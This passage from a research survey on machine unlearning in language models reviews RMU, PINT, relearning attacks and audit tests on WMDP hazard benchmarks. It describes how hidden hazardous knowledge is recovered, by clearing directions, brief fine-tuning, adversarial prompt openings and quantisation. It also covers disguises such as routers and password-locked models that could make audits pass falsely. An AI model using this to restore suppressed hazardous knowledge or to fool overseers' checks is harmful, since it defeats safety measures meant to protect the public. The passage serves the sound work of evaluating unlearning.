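Closing a unit exactly depends on ReLU, and most current language models use smooth functions that shrink differences without erasing them. When Samanta and colleagues switched to GELU, a smooth function, suppression cut the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. In a network with a second ReLU layer, restoring one bias raised the AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, so restoring a single parameter is unlikely to reopen anything in a model with dozens of layers.

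Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small transformers, which are closer to language models than Boolean networks are. They trained a transformer to count one letter, then fine-tuned it to count another on texts where the second count was often one higher than the first. The model could therefore often get the new count by counting the first letter and adding one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old skill.

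They also took models that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. After one such fine-tuning, 12 per cent of the stories still had a twist, the same as for a model that had never trained on twists. Thirty steps of training on twists raised the share to 56 per cent in the fine-tuned model and 31 per cent in the other.

Nobody can check these verdicts by reading the weights of an ordinary language model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many non-zero weights have an individual explanation in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, but almost none do in ordinary transformers. The alternative is to plant the knowledge, as Yang and Yeung (2026) did in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They taught invented facts to language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, then hid the facts without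 removing them.

One of their disguises subtracts 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers. A set of output-based tests accepted this in 12 of 45 cases because the lowered scores happened to be close to those of a model that had never learned the facts. Like zeroing an output weight, the subtraction doesn't change the hidden states, so the input-set test should detect it.

Their other disguise is a router that sends every prompt naming a forgotten subject to the original model, which never learned the facts, and all other prompts to the trained one. An output test rejected it in 35 of 45 cases. The router is the language-model version of the lowered bias, and it would probably pass the input-set test. The hidden states for prompts that name the subject come from a model without the knowledge, so the sets would show no trace of it at any layer, even though the trained model is still part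 of the system. Prompts that describe a subject without naming it could reach the trained model, because the router matches exact names.

Both disguises are deliberate, but ordinary unlearning may do something similar. The best evidence is from *Erase or Hide?*, which examined models with three billion parameters. It estimates each neuron's contribution to a forgotten answer as the neuron's value times the gradient of the answer's probability. After most of the common unlearning methods, contributions against the answer had grown more than contributions in favour had shrunk. *Erase or Hide?* then trained the models on 1,000 unrelated instructions. A Qwen model unlearned by gradient ascent got 64 per cent of the forgotten questions right again, compared with 36 per cent or less for the other standard methods, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

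## RMU: an unlearning method that makes hazardous inputs look alike inside the model

Most unlearning methods train a model to change its outputs, and its hidden states change only as a side effect. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced together with WMDP, trains the hidden states directly. It pushes every state that the model computes on hazardous text towards one fixed vector. If this worked perfectly, all hazardous inputs would have the same state, and the input-set test would indicate that the knowledge was gone. Later work showed that most of the knowledge was still in the model.

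### How RMU works

The developer first chooses a layer, a number c and a random vector u of length 1, which stays the same throughout training. Write h(t) for the hidden state at token t in the model under training, and h₀(t) for the state in a frozen copy of the original. For a text of L tokens, the two parts of the loss are

forget loss = (1/L) Σₜ ‖h(t) − cu‖²

retain loss = (1/L) Σₜ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

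and training minimises

forget loss + α · retain loss,

averaged over many texts. The forget loss applies to hazardous text. It measures how far each token's state is from the target cu, which is the same for every token whatever the text is about. The retain loss applies to harmless text and penalises any departure from the original states. The number α sets the balance between the two.

For Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, Li and colleagues chose layer 7, c = 6.5 and α = 1200. For the larger Yi-34B, they chose layer 15, c = 300 and α = 350. Training changes only the feed-forward steps of the chosen layer and the two before it. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and computing texts for the retain loss, but RMU worked better with Wikipedia text on other subjects because closely related texts helped the model relearn what it should forget.

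The target is random because its direction turned out not to matter. An earlier version of the method, CUT, steered the states towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding. Further experiments showed that CUT worked because it made the states longer. Each layer rescales its input, so one very large component shrinks everything else and makes it harder for later layers to use.

*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2025) describes the intended result as h = cu + e, where e is a small random error. The paper reports that a larger c brings the states closer to the direction of u, but that the forget loss fails to converge at layers where the states are already longer than c. This makes RMU less effective in the middle and late layers. The paper's variant, Adaptive RMU, makes the target's length proportional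 to that of each text's original state, and it works at most layers.

### The original evaluation

Li and colleagues tested three models on WMDP and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25 on both.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
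| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

None of the three rival methods came close to RMU on Zephyr-7B. The best of them on biosecurity still left the model with a score of 43.8 there and lowered its general-knowledge score by seven points. RMU mostly damaged knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, while accuracy on college biology and computer science held up.

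Li and colleagues also trained a linear probe at every layer of the models to pick the right answer from the hidden state, using half the questions for training and half for testing. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and the paper concludes that RMU does not merely hide the information superficially. An automated search for jailbreaks supported this conclusion. It extracted an answer from the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps, although this test used just one question from each field.

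In the same paper, Li and colleagues warn that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because training changes only three layers. When they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity part of the forget set, its performance recovered. They considered such retraining outside their threat model, since a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning as the last step before release.

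Dang and colleagues' analysis suggests why the jailbreak search failed. The search uses gradients to choose changes to the prompt. If the state at layer 7 is close to cu whatever the prompt, changing a word has almost no effect on later layers, and the gradient is close to zero. Dang and colleagues count this as robustness. But a closed unit in a Boolean network also gives no gradient, even when its weights still encode the clause, so we can learn little about what knowledge remains in the model from a search that has no gradient to follow.

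### Moving the average and collapsing the differences

Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, split RMU's forget loss into two parts. For m hidden states z₁, …, z_m with average z̄,

(1/m) Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − cu‖² = ‖z̄ − cu‖² + (1/m) Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − z̄‖².

The cross terms cancel because deviations from an average add up to zero. The first term on the right measures how far the average state is from the target. It can fall to zero while the states remain as spread out as before. The second term measures the spread and is zero only if all the states are identical.

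This second part is almost the same as the condition for passing the input-set test. In the eight-author example, the knowledge counted as removed when all eight fell into one near-identical set, and RMU trains the model to produce such a set. A low score is therefore weak evidence of removal, since it may show only that training achieved its immediate objective. Training could do that by removing the knowledge, but also by overwriting the states at one layer and leaving the knowledge elsewhere in the model's weights.

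Moving the average can also be enough to make the test give a wrong result. Each author's state was (3, c, p), where c (here the city, not RMU's constant) was 1 for Quito and −1 for Tallinn. Suppose a method leaves these three numbers unchanged and adds a fourth, equal to 30 for every author. Brandt and Abel still differ by about 2, but their vectors are now about 30.2 long instead of 3.16. The relative distance between them falls from 0.63 to 0.07, which is within the tolerance of 0.1. All eight authors therefore form one set and the test reports 0 bits, although the city is still in the states. Cosine distance has the same problem, since it falls from about 0.2 to 0.002.

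### PINT: removing only what predicts the forgotten text

Forgetting does not require making all hazardous states identical. Shkabrii and colleagues propose a weaker condition in their method, PINT ("Prefix-representation Independence of the Next Token"). The final-layer state may vary between inputs, as long as it carries no information about the next token of the text to be forgotten.

One of TOFU's fictitious authors has a father who is a florist and a mother who designs games. If RMU gave both parents the same hidden state, the model would have to give the same answer for both. PINT lets the model give different answers that are unrelated to the true ones. After PINT, the model called the father an actor and the mother a professor of literature. A model retrained without the data on this author also invented occupations, a doctor and a military officer.

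To measure dependence, PINT uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). It compares every pair of positions i and j in a batch of forget texts:

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Lᵢⱼ = 1 if the next tokens are the same, and 0 otherwise

HSIC = (1/m²) tr(KHLH)

Here K is close to 1 for similar states and close to 0 for distant ones, the matrix H subtracts averages, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. HSIC is high when positions with similar states tend to have the same next token. It is very similar to the score in the input-set test, with the next token as the target attribute and the gradual cut-off σ in place of the tolerance ε.

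PINT therefore has a similar problem with tolerance. Shkabrii and colleagues set σ from the median distance between states, which gives about 100 on TOFU. When they fixed σ at 10 or less, each state counted as similar only to itself. HSIC then stayed within 15 per cent of its starting value, and the model unlearned almost nothing.

They also prove that HSIC limits how much forgotten text a model can reproduce. Let EM be the share of forgotten tokens that the model predicts correctly, and EM₀ the share it would get right if the true next tokens were drawn at random from the forget set. Then

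EM − EM₀ ≤ C · √HSIC.

EM₀ allows for common words such as "was", which a model can guess without memorising anything. On TOFU it is about 0.01. The factor C depends on how abruptly the model's predictions change between nearby states. C could rise as HSIC falls, which would weaken the guarantee, but in the experiments it never rose enough to cancel the gain. A second result is that, at the same layer, a small RMU loss guarantees a small HSIC, but not the reverse.

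Shkabrii and colleagues compared PINT with six other methods on eight benchmarks, trying about 2,400 settings. They gave each method a score, where 1 means it reached the desired level of forgetting without any loss of usefulness. PINT averaged 0.95 and no other method exceeded 0.90. On Llama-3-70B, PINT cut accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0 to 27.6 per cent, while general knowledge fell by only 0.2 points. On MUSE's news articles, the hardest case, the model lost at least a third of its usefulness under every method, including PINT, before it answered questions about the forgotten articles as poorly as a retrained model.

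In one experiment that bears directly on input sets, researchers taught a small model facts about 1,024 fictitious people. Each person had one of eight occupations and one of eight university subjects, assigned so that neither helped predict the other. The researchers then used RMU and PINT to make the model forget the occupations of 256 people but keep their subjects. Both methods reduced accuracy on occupations to nearly the level of guessing. Accuracy on subjects was still 97 per cent with PINT, but fell from 99 to 19 per cent with RMU, even after the researchers tuned RMU's layer and settings. RMU had apparently removed much of what distinguished one person from another, including facts that the model should have kept.

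### How later work overturned the first evaluation

On hazardous prompts, the hidden states of the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B diverge sharply from those of the original model at the edited layer and have much larger norms. On other prompts, the two models' hidden states stay similar. In effect, the edited layers detect a hazardous context and add a large, nearly constant vector to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. The later layers then produce gibberish.

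If this added vector blocks the answers, removing it should bring them back. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that projecting the vector's direction out of the states at every layer restores fluent answers. It also raises accuracy on the biosecurity questions to 54.2 per cent, recovering about 70 per cent of the accuracy lost to RMU. For cybersecurity, the share recovered is about 45 per cent. RMU's effect thus seemed mostly shallow, though some of the knowledge might have been gone.

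Łucki and colleagues showed that the biosecurity knowledge that the simpler clearing had failed to recover was still in the model. When they cleared a separate direction at each layer, accuracy rose to 64.7 per cent, slightly above the original model's 64.4. They had neither changed the weights nor trained the model further, so it must already have held the knowledge.

They also tested ordinary refusal training and NPO, an unlearning method that makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. The table shows percentage accuracy on the biosecurity questions.

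| Test | Original | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 64.4 | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Answers decoded at the best layer | 66.2 | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| After clearing directions | – | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| After training on 5 forget texts | – | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After training on 10 retain texts | – | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| With an adversarial opening to the prompt | – | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

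Ten retain texts restored about 92 per cent of what RMU had removed, and a thousand restored all of it. Łucki and colleagues call these texts unrelated. The texts were unrelated to the hazardous knowledge but not to the subject, because the retain set covers ordinary biology. Even so, ten texts could not have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand specialist questions.

The adversarial openings worked by changing only the text of the prompt. Łucki and colleagues designed them to keep the model from recognising the hazardous context. RMU's reliance on recognising that context makes it similar to Yang and Yeung's router, which hid the invented facts only when a prompt named the subject. The result also confirms that the earlier jailbreak search failed because the search was weak.

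The second row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who wants to verify unlearning from hidden states. It shows results from the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the states of an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. By this measure, RMU looked the most thorough of the three methods, with accuracy near chance throughout the network. But the RMU model recovered the most knowledge in every test that tried to restore it.

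### What an input-set test would probably have found

We can only infer how an RMU model would do on the input-set test. Suppose an auditor prompts an RMU-trained Zephyr-7B about many viruses, with the target attribute being whether each virus stores its genes as DNA or RNA. This is harmless textbook knowledge, but it belongs to virology, where RMU did much of its unintended damage. Suppose also that the prompts are similar enough to the hazardous texts to trigger the added vector.

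RMU doesn't change any weights before layer 5, so the hidden states there, and therefore the sets, are identical to those of the original model. The model has probably not retrieved the hazardous knowledge by that point. In the original Zephyr-7B, the correct answers can be recovered with the logit lens only from about layer 19. If so, the test would give a score close to zero for both models, and testing these layers can't show whether the knowledge has gone.

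RMU trains layers 5 to 7. If the states at layer 7 are close to cu, as Dang and colleagues assume, all the viruses fall into one near-identical set there, and the score is again about zero.

The layers from 8 onwards keep their original weights, but they receive very similar vectors for every hazardous prompt. The added vector also makes the states longer, which shrinks the distances between them relative to their length. Logit lens results give some idea of how little an auditor would find. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the three incorrect options, the original model's 66.2 per cent accuracy corresponds to 0.54 bits of information about the correct answer, out of a possible 2, and the RMU model's 31.8 per cent corresponds to 0.02 bits. The input-set test reads the states differently, but it would probably show a similar fall, and the auditor would wrongly report removal. The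 Boolean networks showed that this kind of false pass is possible in principle.

Clearing directions restored all the lost biosecurity accuracy, so the states must retain more than cu and random noise. Some of what Dang and colleagues treat as error presumably carries the content of the prompt. But the clearing also affected layers 5 and 6, so it may have changed what reached layer 7 rather than just revealing what was already there.

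The choice of prompts could change the result. If a prompt mentions a virus in a context that the model does not treat as hazardous, the added vector may not appear, and the later layers might group the viruses by genome as before.

### Would testing every layer or checking for normal variation help?

Testing every layer would expose the collapse if the unlearning method acts late in the network. *Representation Unlearning* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) leaves a classifier's original weights unchanged and adds a small transformation f after its second-to-last layer. The transformed state is meant to carry no information about the forgotten inputs. The forget loss is the average of ‖zⱼ − f(z)‖² over states zⱼ from the whole dataset, where z is the state of a forgotten input. By the same algebra as before, this is smallest when f(z) is the average of all those states. Like RMU, the method draws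 the forgotten inputs towards a single point, though a less conspicuous one. An auditor who tested only the transformed states could be misled, but one who also tested the layer before would find the original sets intact.

RMU instead makes its edit at layer 7, before the layers where the answers become readable, so the sets may no longer reveal the knowledge at any layer.

A better reply is that ordinary forgetting would not make the inputs so similar. A model that had never read about viruses would still give "measles" and "smallpox" different states, because they are different words. If the RMU model gives the same state to prompts that have different states in a retrained reference model, something other than forgetting has happened. WMDP has no such reference model, but facts that the model should have kept can partly substitute for one. In the experiment with fictitious people, each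 attribute has eight equally common values, so it carries 3 bits of information. After ideal unlearning, the sets would reveal nothing about occupation but could still reveal all 3 bits about university subject. If both amounts had fallen to nearly zero, the auditor would know that the method had erased too much.

The auditor can also correct for the length of the added vector. A vector that is the same for all inputs cancels out when one state is subtracted from another, so it affects only the length by which the auditor divides. Dividing by the length of the states in the original model instead brings the distance between Abel and Brandt back to 0.63, and the test again detects the full bit of information. This corrects for a shift in the average, but it doesn't help where training has shrunk the differences between inputs.

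Together, these checks would probably have flagged a problem with RMU. But that would show only that the test is uninformative, because representations can collapse at one layer whether or not the knowledge remains elsewhere in the weights.

Developers can also avoid the alarm, intentionally or not. The collapsed states can cluster around a meaningful direction. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced RMU's random vector with one that represents truthfulness, and the models became more truthful in general while still unlearning. The states also don't have to collapse. A variant of RMU in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) uses each input's original state plus random noise as the target, so much of the normal variation can remain.

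PINT is the hardest case for a check on variation, because it trains the model to keep the hidden states varied while removing their connection to the forgotten text. Its low scores would therefore also result partly from its training objective. Some evidence suggests that PINT removes more than RMU does. Linear probes trained on the retain set recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT's hidden states than from those of any other method, even at the layer where the probes worked best.

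Another test used a model whose developers had added known random noise to some of its training texts. The noise leaves a trace in the model's gradients that a statistical test can detect without prompting the model for answers. PINT made the trace undetectable while keeping 91 per cent of the model's original performance on clean text, compared with 63 per cent for the best other method. Shkabrii and colleagues warn that passing current benchmarks does not prove that the information is unrecoverable. They do not report the two checks that exposed RMU: removing directions from the hidden states and briefly training the model on harmless text.

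## Relearning attacks: what returns after a little fine-tuning

Brief training exposed RMU because it changes the weights, whereas the input-set test only examines the states the current weights produce. But if a relearning attack trains the model on the forgotten facts themselves, correct answers afterward don't show whether the model recovered those facts or learned them again.

### Training on some facts and testing others

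Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by never training on the facts they test. They randomly split the facts that the unlearning method has to remove into two parts, T and V. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V.

The facts must be independent, so that someone who knew everything in T still couldn't guess the answers in V. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man was released. If training on the first fact helps a model with the second, the weights must already have held Pac-Man's release date. Training on T only undoes whatever made the whole group of facts hard to retrieve.

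Independent facts are hard to collect. WMDP has two questions about the same program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so training on one would teach the answer to the other. After strict filtering, Deeb and Roger kept only 785 of its 3,260 biosecurity and cybersecurity questions. They also used dates of twentieth-century events ("Years"), facts from school and university subjects with little in common (from MMLU), and random birth years for random names. Llama 3 8B learned the first three kinds of fact in pretraining, its original training on a huge body of text, and the birth years through fine-tuning.

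In every case they trained on 628 questions and tested on 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while the attack used multiple-choice questions. They compared RMU with two other methods. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and the random-answer method trains the model on the wrong options. They considered only settings that cost at most 5 per cent of the model's accuracy on the retain set. Their measure is

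recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T).

| Method | Years, MMLU and WMDP | Random birthdays |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 88% or more | High |
| Gradient difference | 88% or more | Under 35% |
| Random wrong answers | 88% or more | Under 35% |

The recovery rate slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing already gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scores 60 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means a score of 53 per cent, which is still about four fifths of the original's margin over guessing. Training on T brought back most of the forgotten dates even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU to them so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 per cent.

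### The never-trained control and a corrected mistake

Deeb and Roger ran the same attack on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and its best accuracy on V was 31.2 per cent. That is slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but picking the best of several runs raises the figure. Training on T therefore teaches almost nothing about V. The other three datasets contain facts that Llama 3 learned in pretraining, and no copy trained without those facts is available for the same check, so the independence of T and V rests on filtering and judgement.

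Judging by the control, if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35 per cent is about what a model that never knew them would reach, so two of the methods may have removed the birthdays.

The first version of the paper had reported the opposite. The attack seemed to recover the forgotten years, but some names appeared twice in the data with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the data, and the recovery disappeared for those two methods. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) concludes that tests on facts added by fine-tuning, such as TOFU's, may make unlearning look more reliable than it is. The same warning applies to an input-set test tried only on invented authors.

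Deeb and Roger also tested the attack on knowledge they had deliberately hidden in a model. They taught the model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it forget some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35 per cent, while accuracy on similar birthdays that the model should keep was 82 per cent. Training on T raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 per cent. An input-set test at the middle layer should detect this kind of hiding too, because unlearning leaves the hidden states there unchanged.

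### How the verdict depends on the attack

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on an unrelated subject is the clearest way to rule out that the fine-tuning itself taught the model the answers. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* fine-tuned six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on school mathematics. The RMU version went from 28.1 to 69.5 per cent on WMDP's biosecurity questions, close to the original model's 73.2. A version unlearned by gradient difference rose from 26.4 to 54.1, but its general knowledge also rose, from 24.9 to 54.7. The study treats this second result as confounded, because the training repaired the whole model. The result is a poor example of selective forgetting, but the weights must have held much of the biology all along, since school mathematics can't have taught it.

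Multiple-choice scores may overstate how much knowledge returns. The same study recovered answers by removing directions from the hidden states, then examined the model's explanations. The explanation supported the answer for 40 to 47 per cent of the newly correct answers, compared with 60 to 63 per cent of those that had been correct throughout.

Relearning attacks that use less relevant data can miss knowledge the model still has. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that a model can withstand training on the retain set alone and still return most of the forgotten text once the attacker also trains on the forget set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that similar sentence structure matters more for relearning than a similar topic. Training on the forget set itself makes the attack stronger, but it also risks teaching the model the forgotten text again rather than revealing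 what it had kept.

The number of fine-tuning steps also matters. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that a version of Qwen3-8B unlearned by gradient ascent went from 38.9 to 61.0 per cent on biosecurity within 25 steps of training on other questions from the same field. The original model had scored 64.8 per cent. An auditor who stopped after a few steps might have reported that the knowledge had been removed.

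The result can also depend on the learning rate. Deeb and Roger recovered the information from a model designed to resist harmful fine-tuning after trying a wide range of settings. But a model can also resist relearning because unlearning has ruined its general behaviour. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that RMU models regained 27 percentage points under a modest attack, while some other models regained little because of this damage.

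### Why so much unlearning reverses

Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is" in many ways. The model can lose the fact, but it can also get worse at handling the word "capital". Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, estimate that unlearning this fact weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as strongly as it weakens the France fact. The model uses the same representations to process an attacker's training data, so fine-tuning repairs them and the forgotten facts return too.

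If this is right, forgetting should last only if it happens before unlearning does general damage. Sondej and Yang applied the same attack after each of 50 unlearning runs. The attack reversed forgetting that happened after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent, but not earlier forgetting. They found this threshold by trial and error, so other models may need a different one.

CIR tries to avoid the shared damage. The update to a weight matrix is the product of the activation a that enters it and the gradient g that comes back from its output. CIR finds the average activation on the forget texts and the directions in which activations vary most, known as principal components. It then removes these directions v₀, v₁, … one after another from every activation:

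a ← a − (a · vᵢ) vᵢ

CIR does the same to the gradients and computes the update from what is left, which should be specific to individual facts. Sondej and Yang report that CIR lowered post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best rival on biosecurity and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are large mostly because the rivals lowered accuracy so little. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the best rival on biosecurity must have lowered it by less than 1.3 points.

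*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much relearning reverses unlearning's changes to a model's activations in different directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few principal components account for most of the variation in activations on forget texts. Gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along these dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 per cent of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along the minor components.

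Their mathematical argument treats the effect of small weight changes as linear. Let J(x) be the matrix that describes how the hidden state for text x responds to the weights, and g(x) the gradient of the loss with respect to that state. A step of size η on text x then moves the state for another text x′ by

−η J(x′) J(x)ᵀ g(x) ≈ −ηκ g(x),

if J(x′)J(x)ᵀ is roughly a constant κ times the identity matrix. For RMU, g(x) is proportional to the state minus a fixed target, so it varies most where the states do. If the states have variance σₖ² along component k, the squared movement along that component is roughly proportional to σₖ².

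Relearning follows the same pattern. Each step closes a fraction cσₖ² of the remaining gap, where c is a constant, so after n steps

share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−cσₖ²n).

If a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one, an attack that has reversed 90 per cent of the change along the dominant component has reversed only 2.3 per cent along the minor one.

The approximation is crude. Taken literally, it implies that a step on any text moves the states for all texts by the same vector, and a model that worked like that could not learn separate facts. An experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives better support. They computed the unlearning loss after removing 32 directions from the activations, which steers the changes away from those directions. Accuracy on cybersecurity after the attack was 31.6 per cent when they removed the dominant directions, 36.9 per cent when they removed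 middle components, and 37.6 per cent when they removed random directions.

They combined this technique with CIR and with MLP Breaking, a loss from Sondej and Yang that makes the feed-forward steps' outputs unlike the originals. The table gives percentage accuracy on V after unlearning and again after later training on T.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biosecurity | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
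| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| The same, with minor components | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Some of the remaining rise may come from better guessing. Sondej and Yang looked at 28 cybersecurity questions, and the attack helped on 21 of them. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of those 21, but in only one of the other seven.

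The last row is close to what removal would look like, but the knowledge could still be in the model. Deeb and Roger warn that their attack could miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because training on T would then not help recover V. CIR and the minor-component method are designed to change only what is specific to each fact. Training on the forgotten facts themselves, and comparing how fast the model learns them with how fast a model that never knew them does, would help distinguish removal from hiding.

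### Relearning without real data

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) audit image classifiers that should no longer recognise one class, such as horses. They feed random vectors to the classifier's last layer, relabel some of those the classifier is least confident about as the forgotten class, and retrain only that layer. They use real images only afterwards, to measure accuracy. Random vectors contain no information about what a horse looks like, so any recovery depends on the hidden states still separating horses from other things.

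The method doesn't require the random vectors to resemble real ones. Let μ_S be the average of the relabelled vectors and μ_E the average hidden state of real images from the forgotten class. If

μ_S · μ_E > |r|,

where r is an approximation error, the relabelled vectors push the last layer towards recognising the forgotten class. The proof covers only their contribution to a single training step.

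The results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, show why a control is essential. The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten class.

| Model | After unlearning | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% |

The retrained network never saw the class, yet it "relearned" it well enough to recognise a third of the images because the class resembles others. Without the retrained network for comparison, an auditor would wrongly conclude that SCRUB had failed. Bad Teacher and DELETE, however, had clearly left the class almost intact.

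Dehghani and colleagues call this audit relearning, although it changes only the last layer. Like the input-set test, it examines hidden states produced by fixed weights, and it would miss knowledge stored only in the weights of earlier layers.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

Knowledge can also return without any training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantising an unlearned model's weights (storing them with fewer bits) can restore what it had forgotten. This may be because unlearning methods change the weights very little, to protect the model's other abilities, so many weights round to the same values as the original model's.

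*Reversing unlearning with compression techniques* measured the average probability that a model gives to the forgotten answers. The original model scored 0.992, and the reference level for successful forgetting was 0.104.

| Method | Unlearned | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 |

Unlearning usually has to change the weights by much less than half a rounding step for rounding to remove its effect. *QUAIL* (2026) states that the effect disappears if most weights change by less than half a step. But if weights are spread evenly between the rounding points, a change of size δ with steps of size Δ gives a share δ/Δ of them a new rounded value, so changes of just under half a step would still alter almost half the rounded weights. The formula also explains why rounding to 4 bits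 matters so much more than rounding to 8. With 16 evenly spaced values instead of 256, each step is 17 times as wide, so a change of half an 8-bit step alters half the rounded weights at 8 bits but only about 3 per cent at 4 bits.

Rounding the weights adds no information about the forgotten facts, so any that return must still have been in the unlearned model. Their return is therefore unusually clear evidence of suppression. If none return, the facts may still be there, because a method can survive rounding just by changing the weights more. Higher learning rates do this but somewhat weaken the model's other abilities, and *KUDA* (2026) reports an unlearning method that withstands both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. Since rounding changes the weights, an input-set audit of the full-precision model doesn't cover the compressed version that people may use.

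### Models that never saw the data

The ideal control for hazardous knowledge is a model trained without it, which researchers now build by filtering the pretraining data. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) scored at chance on questions about a harmless proxy for biothreat knowledge when they had to complete the answer without seeing options.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia and measured how many steps of fine-tuning each needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. A model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps. A model trained without the biology articles needed 325, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 350. RMU had therefore left the model much closer to its old knowledge than a model that had never been trained on the biology articles.

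Their own method trains a small set of weights to hold the biology, then sets those weights to zero. The resulting model also needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn the biology. Because this model was slightly worse in general, they compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, and the learning curves eventually met.

The newest comparison complicates the use of filtered models as a standard. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a web corpus and trained models of up to a billion parameters on the rest. During pretraining they also took occasional gradient-ascent steps on some of the removed documents. They then counted the medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on research papers. For the largest models, the results were:

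| Model | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtered documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtered documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtered medical words and phrases | 0.23 million |
| Filtered documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

The last model took 20 times as much text as the first, although it had no additional medical knowledge to lose. Slow relearning can therefore come from resistance to training as well as from a lack of knowledge. If a similar technique worked on a model that did have the knowledge, that model could relearn more slowly than a filtered one and wrongly pass the test. In an extreme case Roger describes, a model reveals hazardous information only to someone who enters a password, and fine-tuning can't make it reveal the information without the password.

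Absolute token counts from one study are also hard to apply to another. Shilov and colleagues' filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to reach its target loss, while Glarou and Jaggi's needed about 100,000 tokens of medical text. The two studies used different models, texts and target losses, so an auditor needs a control that matches the model under test.

### Relearning and input sets compared

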